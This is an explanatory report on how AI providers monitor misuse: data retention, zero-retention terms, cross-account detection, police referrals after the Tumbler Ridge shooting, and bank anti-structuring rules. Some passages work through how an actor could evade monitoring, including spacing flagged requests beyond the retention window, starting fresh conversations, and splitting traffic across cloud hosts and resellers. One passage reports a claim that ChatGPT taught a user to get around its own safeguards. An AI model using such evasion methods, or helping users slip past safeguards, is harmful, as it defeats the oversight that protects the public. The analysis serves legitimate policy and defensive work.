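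The agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. Anthropic abandoned the same kind of hidden measure for Fable 5, although the agencies propose it for a narrower group. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies already check answer quality for signs of countermeasures, so determined copiers may notice the changes.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly links a customer to a campaign and the others act on its warning, that customer could lose access to several services at once. The risk is greatest for people whose requests pass through the same proxy networks as an attacker's. Companies could reduce this risk by treating a shared indicator as a reason to investigate and banning the account only if their own records support the link.

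## How long providers keep the evidence

A provider can connect a new attempt with an earlier one only while it still has a record of the earlier one. Providers usually delete ordinary API requests after about 30 days, which is long enough to expose a fast campaign but possibly not a slow one. They can keep flagged material for years, but the harmless-looking requests around it expire first, and a provider needs those to recognize a task that someone has split up.

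### Twelve flags in 180 days

Suppose a monitor flags an actor twelve times at equal intervals from day 1 to day 180, and a person reviews the account once its record holds three flags. If the provider keeps flags permanently, the third triggers a review on about day 34. The flags are about 16 days apart, so if the provider deletes each one after 30 days, the record never holds more than two and no one reviews the account.

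If *k* flags trigger a review and the provider keeps records for *W* days, an actor avoids review by spacing the flags more than *W*/(*k* − 1) days apart. When three flags trigger a review, the gap has to be more than 15 days if records are kept for 30 days, and more than a year if they are kept for two years.

Few actors could space their flags so evenly, because they choose when to send requests but not which ones the monitor flags. If the twelve flags fell at random across the six 30-day periods, the chance of exactly two in each would be 12!/(2⁶ × 6¹²), or about 0.3 per cent. In every other case, at least one period would contain three or more flags, and even the short record would lead to a review.

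If the monitor flagged all forty failures in the ten-step example and the actor slowed to one flagged failure every 16 days, the project would take about 21 months. Open models lag behind closed ones in hacking by much less than that, so the actor might do better to wait for one. But if the monitor flagged only a tenth of failures, the project would take about two months, and the provider's short retention period would become a serious weakness. Spreading the work over several unlinked accounts would shorten the project further.

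### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

By default, OpenAI saves ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, then erases them within 30 days, with some exceptions. Its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allows it to keep data longer for security, safety or legal reasons. An attacker can therefore limit the retention of an unflagged chat to about a month by deleting it immediately. OpenAI says owners of ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces can set their own retention period of at least 90 days.

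Anthropic keeps a consumer's chats in back-end storage for up to 30 days, or for five years if the consumer lets it train on them. If its automated systems flag a chat as a breach of the Usage Policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

For API customers, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. The terms don't specify whether a count of past violations outlasts the logs. If the count doesn't, an ordinary API account's record is close to the 30-day one in the example.

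Anthropic's position on ordinary API customers is less clear. Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls a 30-day setting standard, but also says the company doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, or five years if the user allows training |
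| Ordinary API requests | Up to 30 days | 30 days under the standard setting |
| API requests under ZDR | Not stored after the answer, except suspected child abuse images | Not stored after the answer, unless flagged |
| Flagged text | Longer than usual if safety or the law requires it | Up to two years |
| Classifier scores | Up to 30 days for the API, with the same exceptions | Up to seven years for flagged chats |

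Separate rules apply to account data. OpenAI treats billing information, usage statistics and account details as "system data" rather than customer content. Anthropic keeps the profiles that businesses create for their end users until those businesses delete them. These records can still link two accounts after the customer content is deleted.

Google keeps some information about Gemini users, such as how often they use the apps, until they delete their Google account, according to a clause that ConductAtlas quotes. Concentrate AI, which resells access to many companies' models, says Google also offers zero data retention (ZDR) for Gemini, but only through its Vertex cloud service and only if ZDR is enabled for the customer's API key.

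### Zero data retention for the strongest models

Anthropic no longer offers zero data retention (ZDR) by default for its most capable models. Under the policy in *Covered Models*, it keeps prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for at least 30 days. The same policy applies to the matching Mythos models, which only approved partners can use. A customer with ZDR can use these models by accepting retention in one workspace and can keep ZDR in the others.

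*Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic keeps data because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Thirty days of records would cover much of the activity in the campaigns Anthropic has described, including the three weeks in which criminals used one stolen key. But slow campaigns are harder to detect, so we can't tell from the known cases how many last longer than thirty days.

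Anthropic expected its 30-day data retention rule to be unpopular, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, and soon made an exception. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications. The exception doesn't cover Mythos, and Anthropic can withdraw it in response to misuse. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the original rule had led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use. That headline overstates the change because 30 days is still the default for both Fable and Mythos.

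OpenAI still offers zero data retention for its frontier models but reserves the right to withdraw it from particular customers for particular models. Under one option, called Safety Retention, OpenAI can store requests that its classifiers flag and have people read them, in order to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first. This is fair to an honest business, and a user who is misusing the business's account may never learn of the notice. If the business itself is the attacker, though, it can stop or move elsewhere before retention begins.

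### Classifiers without stored requests

Under ZDR, a provider can still check each request and answer as they pass through its systems, and block either. Anthropic applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement to all traffic, including from customers with the temporary exception.

These classifiers can often process more than the latest message, because software that uses a chat model usually resends the earlier conversation with each request. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* describes OpenAI's zero-data-retention (ZDR) monitoring as working session by session. An attacker can get around this by starting a new conversation for each part of a task.

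Providers can also keep a classifier's result after the text is gone. OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) terms exclude customer content from its logs, but they describe classifier outputs as metadata derived from that content. OpenAI can therefore probably count how often a ZDR customer triggers its classifiers, even though it can't read the requests afterward. Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years, even under ZDR. An actor who openly asks for a weapon forty times can still accumulate risk under either company's terms. ZDR mainly helps actors whose individual requests look harmless.

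### When a cloud company holds the records

Many businesses buy access to a model through a cloud company, which may then hold the records. Anthropic is responsible for the data when customers use Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Claude Platform on AWS or the Google Cloud version that Anthropic manages. The cloud company is responsible when they use Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages. An attacker who sends half of a project's requests through Bedrock and half directly to Anthropic would leave an incomplete record in each place.

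It is unclear how much of the Bedrock half Anthropic can see. In June 2026, AWS began requiring customers who wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let AWS retain their data and share it with the model's provider. Anthropic says the retained data stays in AWS. The data could be shared and still stay there if Anthropic's automated systems examine it in AWS without copying it.

Resellers can spread the evidence across more companies. According to Concentrate AI, zero data retention (ZDR) for a model is often available only from a host other than its developer. For example, Z.ai's GLM models are available with ZDR from hosts such as DeepInfra and Novita. The reseller then knows who the customer is and the host processes the request, but the developer may have no record of either.

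### The case for deleting quickly

Almost everyone whose requests a provider stores has done nothing wrong. If 100 of 10 million users are attackers, the provider stores the conversations of 99,999 innocent people for every attacker. A provider can't leak conversations it has deleted, so a breach exposes more text when retention is longer. If use stayed steady, extending retention from 30 days to two years would expose about 24 times as much.

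Many of these conversations are confidential. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports as examples of data that only certain people may see. A business may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts when another company starts holding such data.

Data-protection law also favours short retention. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. It covers only personal data, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates it is too strong. A provider can argue that detecting misuse justifies keeping data for 30 days, but it would have a much harder time justifying a permanent archive of every conversation.

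People may also avoid asking about an illness, a crime or a political cause if they think someone could see the conversation later. This harm is hard to measure because there is no record of the questions people decide not to ask.

A court can require a provider to keep data it had promised to delete. In May 2025, during The New York Times' copyright lawsuit, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI normally schedules deleted chats for erasure within 30 days. According to VentureBeat, the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, including deleted and temporary chats, as well as API customers without a zero data retention arrangement. Enterprise and Edu subscribers were exempt. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI returned to its usual deletion periods, but it had to keep the data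 it had already set aside.

The order reduced users' privacy but probably did little to help OpenAI detect misuse. The company stored the preserved chats in a separate system that only a few legal and security staff could access, so its misuse monitors presumably couldn't use them.

### Keeping less than the full text

Providers have several options between storing everything and storing nothing. These options protect innocent users, but they differ in how well they preserve evidence across accounts.

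**Keeping only flagged text** means the provider doesn't store most users' text but can still count flags over a long period. If it can link two accounts, it can also compare their flagged requests. But it loses the parts of a split task that no monitor flagged. To pool weak signals across accounts over several months, a provider would have to keep requests that are only slightly suspicious, and many of those would come from innocent specialists.

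**Keeping scores without text** is less intrusive than keeping both. Anthropic may keep a classifier score for five years after deleting the text that produced it. The score can still add to the count for an account, or for several accounts that the provider has linked by other means. But the provider can't tell from a score that two accounts are working on the same project. Nobody can check whether the score was a mistake either, so a virologist appealing over three old flags would have no conversation to point to.

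Storing embeddings instead would preserve more of the connection between requests, since monitors such as TwinGate can use them to match parts of the same task. But an embedding still reveals roughly what someone asked about.

**Automated summaries without identities** can show a pattern across accounts. Anthropic's Clio tool analyses how people use Claude while protecting their data. A summary of this kind could reveal that forty accounts had asked for parts of the same malware, which might be enough for the provider to repair a safeguard. To ban anyone, the provider would need a way to trace the summary back to the accounts. It could store that link separately and restrict who may use it, but users would have to trust it to enforce the restriction.

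**Leaving the records with the customer** is the newest compromise. OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. Its newer system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions held in storage that the customer controls. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives only the category and severity of an alert, and its staff can't read the content unless the customer chooses to share it.

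Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began introducing in phases in autumn 2026, are similar. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of activity, which the customer can store in its own cloud account, and send flags directly to the customer. A rolling window has the same weakness as the 30-day record in the first example, unless the flags are kept longer than the activity data. The Stack reports that customers will store this data under their own retention policies, so how long it is kept may vary between businesses.

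Both systems have to keep some representation of past behaviour. In CBINews' *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without one. In his view, zero data retention (ZDR) moves the work of investigating to the customer.

That works well against someone who has stolen a company's API key, because the company wants to catch the thief and knows what its normal traffic looks like. It works badly if the company is the attacker, since it would then receive the warnings and control the evidence. A provider could respond by cutting off customers whose records go missing, but it would still have only its own alerts to justify a ban or a referral.

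It is also unclear how well customer-held records can expose a campaign that spans several businesses. Anthropic says its system will monitor across accounts, and OpenAI lists coordination between accounts among the risks it wants to detect. Comparing fifty employees' accounts at one bank is relatively easy because the bank's records are in one place. To connect fifty seemingly unrelated businesses, the provider would need to compare information from each business's separate records. An alert's category and severity are probably too vague for that comparison.

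Special hardware might let software compare sensitive records without showing them to the provider's staff. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, discusses ways to do this in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, including confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software is running. Tetali counts appeals, security incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Appeals are particularly awkward because the staff who would normally decide whether a flag was mistaken can't see the conversation.

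## When providers report users to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence and decided not to tell the police. She continued on a second account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A US court is considering whether the company is liable. A police referral can put a user at risk in a way that a ban alone often can't, but American law mostly lets AI companies decide when to report planned violence. A company that reports more users will also send police to more innocent people.

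### From the first flag to the apology

OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that roughly a dozen employees debated what to do. Some wanted to contact the police, but OpenAI banned the account instead. According to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, the company required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others before referring a user to police, and it says the account didn't meet that threshold.

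On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before shooting herself. Another 27 people were hurt, according to Origo's *Kanada pert indított az OpenAI ellen a tragikus iskolai lövöldözés után* (2026).

OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting. According to the province's account in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026), a government representative met OpenAI staff on 11 February to discuss a possible Canadian office, in a meeting arranged weeks earlier. The next day, OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and an official connected them. The province says OpenAI told nobody in government that it might have evidence about the shooting.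 The request suggests that the staff involved had no RCMP contact of their own, which could also have slowed a referral in 2025.

OpenAI later disclosed the second account. The company says it didn't know about it until after the shooting, according to Dnews' *OpenAI*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. So the ban closed one account but didn't keep the person off the service.

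Local police had visited Van Rootselaar's family home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know this in June 2025, and the police didn't know about the conversations.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter apologising to the town for the failure to report the account.

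### What the two sides dispute

The people suing OpenAI say that its safety reviewers considered the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that company leaders overruled them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports their claims that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, was responsible for the decision and that OpenAI put its reputation ahead of safety. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that investigators report to him.

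Both sides agree that OpenAI considered a referral and didn't make one. The company's internal records could show what the reviewers recommended and who made the decision. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs are seeking all of these records.

In September 2026, a reporter for the American magazine Mother Jones revealed some of the conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes his claim that ChatGPT taught Van Rootselaar how to get around its own safeguards. If he is right, she was learning to evade the safeguards while the service's monitors were collecting evidence about her. But we can't tell from a selection of conversations whether those from June 2025 met OpenAI's test.

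OpenAI's own figures are also hard to interpret. In a November filing, the company said that the account averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day after that. It added that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Since OpenAI closed the first account in June, the averages can't describe that account alone. British Columbia and the school district refer to more than 29,000 messages. The two totals may count different things. For example, only one might include ChatGPT's replies.

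If the averages are right, Van Rootselaar sent only about 300 messages in the three months before the shooting. A monitor would have had far fewer messages to review than in the months before November.

### Forty-one lawsuits

Relatives and victims filed seven suits against OpenAI in California in April 2026. On 2 September, teachers, students and the school's principal announced 30 more. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation.

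British Columbia, which had been reviewing its legal options since the summer, sued later that month. It wants OpenAI to pay the exceptional costs of the shooting, including the cost of replacing the school, which the authorities are demolishing. It also wants access to the conversations, independent audits of OpenAI's safety practices, and a system that automatically ends some violent conversations. The province objects to the principle that ChatGPT should assume users have good intentions. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports a further claim that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it promised after the shooting.

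OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. In its motions, the company says the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). OpenAI also points out that the witnesses and records are there.

On 18 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits on other grounds. It argues that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that the company had no duty to warn the police. It also says ChatGPT is a changing online service, not a product, so the law on defective products doesn't apply.

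The two sides also disagree about how much the public may read. OpenAI wants the full account history to stay sealed, saying its release could harm the RCMP's investigation. British Columbia and the school district want to black out only the sensitive parts of the more than 4,000 pages. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing for 17 December on the request to move the cases and a request from the Wall Street Journal's publisher to unseal the records.

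A judge can dismiss a suit because the law imposes no duty, even if everything the plaintiffs allege is true. So OpenAI could win without anyone establishing what its reviewers thought in June 2025.

### A more flexible test

OpenAI's standard, published on 28 April 2026, still requires an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. But the company calls its criteria flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, OpenAI could still make a referral even if the user never mentioned the school.

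The word "imminent" remains a problem. Almost eight months passed between the flag and the shooting, so reviewers could have predicted the violence correctly and still decided that the case failed the test. Requiring an imminent risk makes sense when officers need to act the same day, but it works less well for a threat that develops slowly, where a check on access to guns or a visit from a mental health worker might help more. A provider could make a second, less urgent kind of referral for these cases, but it would cover many more people who never become violent.

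OpenAI treats danger to the user differently. In September 2025, it said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025).

OpenAI can also alert someone other than the police. Since July 2026, it has notified parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, if the parent has linked the two accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). In April, it was also preparing a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These alerts are less drastic than a police visit, but someone who is hiding a plan is unlikely to set one up.

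### What the law requires and what it permits

Several laws deal with reports to the authorities, but few of them require a provider to report a user who is planning violence.

| Law | What triggers it | Must the provider report? |
|---|---|---|
| US child protection law (18 USC 2258A) | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking or enticement | Yes |
| The same law | Signs that someone is planning such an offence | No, but it may |
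| US communications privacy law (18 USC 2702) | A good-faith belief that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | No, but it may |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Yes, if the service counts as hosting |
| Canadian federal privacy law (PIPEDA) | An emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security | No, but it may |

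US federal law requires providers of electronic communication and remote computing services to report child abuse material they find to NCMEC, the national clearing house, which passes the reports on to the police. Since 2024, providers have had to preserve the reported material for a year, and the largest face fines of up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report. Federal law doesn't require providers to search for such material, and it has no similar duty to report a user who describes a plan to shoot people.

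Section 2702 generally bars communication services from disclosing the contents of messages, with exceptions such as emergencies. It is debatable whether a chatbot conversation counts as a protected communication, since the company runs the system that receives the message. Whether or not Section 2702 applies, OpenAI's policy has a similar emergency exception. When a government requests user data, OpenAI (2026) discloses it only in response to valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

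The EU's Digital Services Act sets a lower threshold, because the crime doesn't have to be imminent. A hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities, whether the crime has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. The duty applies to hosting services, which store information for users at their request. Uploaded files and saved chats may fit that description better than an answer the model has just generated, and Anthropic's transparency report under the Act covers only parts of Claude.ai. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, so a provider's duty to report arises only once it becomes aware of something suspicious.

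Canada has required internet services to report child sexual abuse material since 2011, but in other emergencies its privacy law permits disclosure without requiring it. A company that uses the emergency provision must tell the user in writing without delay, which could warn someone the police are about to visit. A separate provision lets companies report suspected crimes to the government on their own initiative. An earlier online harms bill, which dealt mainly with social media, lapsed in January 2025. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government was developing legislation on privacy and online harms and had not ruled out any options.

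Neither of California's two relevant laws would normally require a company to tell the police about a user who is planning violence. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But critical safety incidents are events such as a catastrophe caused by a model or a loss of control over it, so one person's plan to attack a school would not normally qualify.

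### Therapists and chatbots

No statute requires referrals for planned violence, so the plaintiffs need another source for the duty. One of them, Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the shooting, invokes a duty to protect other people. California courts recognized such a duty for therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient at the university had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that if a therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

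Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI says it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists. The company has a good case if the duty depends on a professional relationship. A therapist is trained to assess patients and examines a limited number of them, whereas OpenAI has a vast number of users whom its staff never meet, and a written conversation may be fiction or a joke.

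The comparison with therapists is stronger for the few accounts that people review. In June 2025, trained staff read the conversations and considered whether the user was dangerous, which is closer to what a therapist does than automated scanning is. People also confide in ChatGPT as they might in a therapist. A court could impose a duty once staff have reviewed an account, without making OpenAI responsible for every message.

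Even a therapist might not have been liable on these facts. California later limited psychotherapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's claim that no message mentioned the school would matter under that rule, although the plaintiffs could argue that other messages identified potential victims. If Judge Corley sends the cases to British Columbia, the courts there may not apply California's rule.

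### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* describes all of them as cases of credible and imminent attack planning. But OpenAI's post of 30 October gives no breakdown by outcome or place, so that description may be too specific.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. A count of referrals would be more useful if the report also included how many people the police identified, how many they judged dangerous, and how many had already lost an account. Outsiders could then estimate how often a flag leads to consequences for the user. They would still not know about dangerous users whom OpenAI never flagged or decided not to report.

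The decision involves several groups within OpenAI. In a talk for OpenAI's online forum, a member of its investigations team says the team starts from weak signals and uses AI tools to find patterns and decide what human reviewers should look at. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, testified to a British public inquiry in November that experts in the legal team make the judgement calls about referrals. He said the process had improved since Tumbler Ridge.

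Anthropic shares technical indicators from hacking campaigns with the authorities, which can help investigators find a network even if nobody knows who runs it, whereas a report about a violent user is of little use unless it leads police to a particular person. Redwood Research proposed going further than either company's published practice by reporting everyone found seeking help with biological weapons.

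### What police can do with a report

The police can combine a report with information that the provider doesn't have. In an invented example, a user's conversations alone suggest a one in 1,000 chance that the user will attack someone. If a past removal of firearms is 50 times as common among attackers as among other flagged users, adding that fact raises the chance to about 5 per cent. This calculation treats the two pieces of evidence as independent, but it shows why a provider could reasonably report a user it considers unlikely to attack. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI and the police each had part of the evidence.

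Officers could talk to the person and their family, check whether they have guns, or arrange a mental health assessment. In some places, a court can order the removal of weapons without a criminal conviction. If the police want more of the user's conversations, OpenAI's policy requires legal process unless there is an emergency. A report may also have to cross a border before local police can act, as happened with the Brazilian farmer.

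A warning doesn't guarantee that the police will prevent an attack. In the *Tarasoff* case, the therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient, thought he was rational and let him go. The police in Tumbler Ridge had already visited the house and removed guns, but the shooting still happened. This makes it hard to know whether a referral in June 2025 would have saved anyone, although it would have given the police another reason to return.

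Prosecution requires more than suspicion. A man in North Carolina is suing OpenAI because he believes ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. He had gone to the police himself, and prosecutors charged her in 2025 but dropped the case for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

### Missed warnings and mistaken visits

The main argument for referring more people is that missing an attacker can lead to enormous harm. The public inquiry at which Fishman testified followed the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in 2024. The inquiry reviewed more than 30 cases in which AI tools had assisted in mass casualty attacks, with over 70 deaths in total. Providers could not necessarily have prevented those deaths by calling the police. For example, a 16-year-old in Finland allegedly got a map of a school campus from ChatGPT. Many people have innocent reasons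 to want such a map, so there would have been little reason to flag that request on its own.

A looser standard also produces more mistakes. Suppose a provider's investigators examine 1,000 worrying accounts a year, ten of which belong to future attackers. Under a strict standard, they refer 50 accounts, including four of the ten. Under a looser one, they refer 400, including eight. The looser standard finds four more attackers but adds 346 mistaken referrals. If the police can stop one in four of the attackers they hear about, the looser standard prevents one more attack a year.

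Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the police treat the other 346 people. A short conversation with each of them may be justified if it prevents a mass shooting. But an armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis could end in injury or death, and a person under an authoritarian government could face prison for something they wrote in private. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, saying it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress of involving the police unnecessarily.

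Some users object to any reporting. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger after OpenAI revealed in 2025 that it scans conversations and that its reviewers may report users who plan to harm others. People may be more willing to discuss violent thoughts with a chatbot than with someone they know. If they expect a police visit, they may stop discussing them, and the chatbot can't calm them or direct them to a doctor. This matters most for people who are frightened by their thoughts and don't intend to act on them.

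The same fear could put off a real attacker, who might then plan without AI or use an open-weight model. A referral policy can therefore catch fewer attackers as it becomes better known, though it may also deter some of them from seeking help with an attack.

### The incentive not to look

A provider can't report what it hasn't noticed, so a legal duty based on knowledge can discourage monitoring. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger case because OpenAI flagged the account and employees discussed it. A company that collected no flags and stored no conversations would have fewer records for a court to examine. Laura Huey, a sociologist, told Global News that police rely on commercial companies to act in the public interest, while those companies want to protect their assets.

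But ignoring misuse is also legally risky. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow argues that ChatGPT either failed to connect the warning signs or was never properly designed to recognize the threat. Under that theory, a company could be liable because it didn't look for signs of danger. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss amended claims over the shooting.

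Lawmakers could reduce the incentive by requiring a reasonable level of monitoring and protecting companies that make careful, good-faith decisions, even if those decisions turn out to be wrong. That would weaken some victims' claims and require lawmakers to define reasonable monitoring, which is difficult for services that promise customers not to store their data. A duty to report every suspicion would be simpler, but it would give providers a reason to protect themselves by sending the police many weak reports.

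### A ban without a referral

A ban without a referral may add almost no lasting risk for someone who can open another account. In the ten-step example, suppose each failed attempt has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a ban, replacement accounts are unlimited, and police stop half of the people referred to them. If the provider refers every user it bans, the chance of finishing the project is 39 per cent. That chance rises to 61 per cent if the provider refers half of them and 91 per cent if it refers one in ten. If it refers nobody, every actor who keeps trying eventually finishes.

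That example involves many requests for forbidden help, so it fits a weapons project better than a shooting. Someone planning a shooting may need only a few answers, or none. Closing their account doesn't remove the means of attack, and the provider may be unable to monitor them if they move to another service. A referral is useful in these cases even if the user never tries to return.

A ban can still matter later if the provider recognizes the person. Violent conversations on a second account after a ban would be stronger evidence than the first account alone, and could justify reconsidering a referral to the police. In Van Rootselaar's case, OpenAI didn't connect the two accounts until after the shooting.

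## What bank reporting shows about split transactions

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the 1970s, and Congress made it a crime in 1986 to split a transaction to avoid a report. The reports often help investigators who already have a suspect, but few of the millions that banks file each year start an investigation. Authorities around the world recover only a tiny share of criminal money. AI providers could copy some of the rules against splitting, but they can't add up fragments of knowledge the way a bank adds up dollars.

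### Two kinds of report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank files a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. The report is routine and doesn't mean the bank suspects anything. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, received 21.5 million of them in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

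The federal regulation *Aggregation*, published online in the eCFR, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. Transactions at all of the bank's US branches count together. Without this rule, a customer could avoid a currency transaction report (CTR) by splitting $12,000 into two equal deposits. In an example from FinCEN, someone deposits $5,000 into a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 into an employer's account. If the bank knows about both deposits, it must report the $11,000 total.

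The rule covers only one day, so someone with $100,000 could deposit $9,500 a day and finish in eleven business days without a CTR. It also depends on what a single bank knows, so someone who splits the deposits among ten banks in one afternoon may also avoid a CTR.

A second kind of report, the suspicious activity report (SAR), covers part of these gaps. According to eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file a SAR when a transaction involves or adds up to at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is hiding criminal money or evading the reporting rules. It must also file if the transaction makes no apparent sense for that customer. The rule has no one-day limit and covers attempted transactions, so a deposit the bank turns away can lead to a report.

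Splitting transactions can draw attention to the money it is meant to hide. A 1988 Treasury ruling in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Appendix A to Part 103*) describes a customer who came in every day to buy cashier's checks with $9,000 to $9,900 in cash, tried to use a different teller each time, and was reluctant to give a name. No day's total passed the $10,000 reporting threshold, but the pattern was suspicious. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), about 1.3 million suspicious activity reports mentioned structuring (splitting transactions to avoid reporting) in the 2023 fiscal year, or 29 per cent of all those filed.

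### The gambler and the shopkeeper

The maximum sentence for structuring is normally five years in prison, under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It rises to ten if the person breaks another federal law at the same time, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

The best-known case began in October 1988, when Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Reno casino. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash, and an official told him that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. The banks had the same duty to report, so he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, all from different banks. A jury convicted him of structuring. The trial judge had told the jurors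 that to convict, they had to find that Ratzlaf knew about the banks' duty and tried to get around it, but not that he knew this was illegal.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court voted 5–4 to reverse Ratzlaf's conviction. The law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was a crime. Justice Ginsburg pointed out that people also split transactions for reasons unrelated to drugs or fraud. She imagined a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

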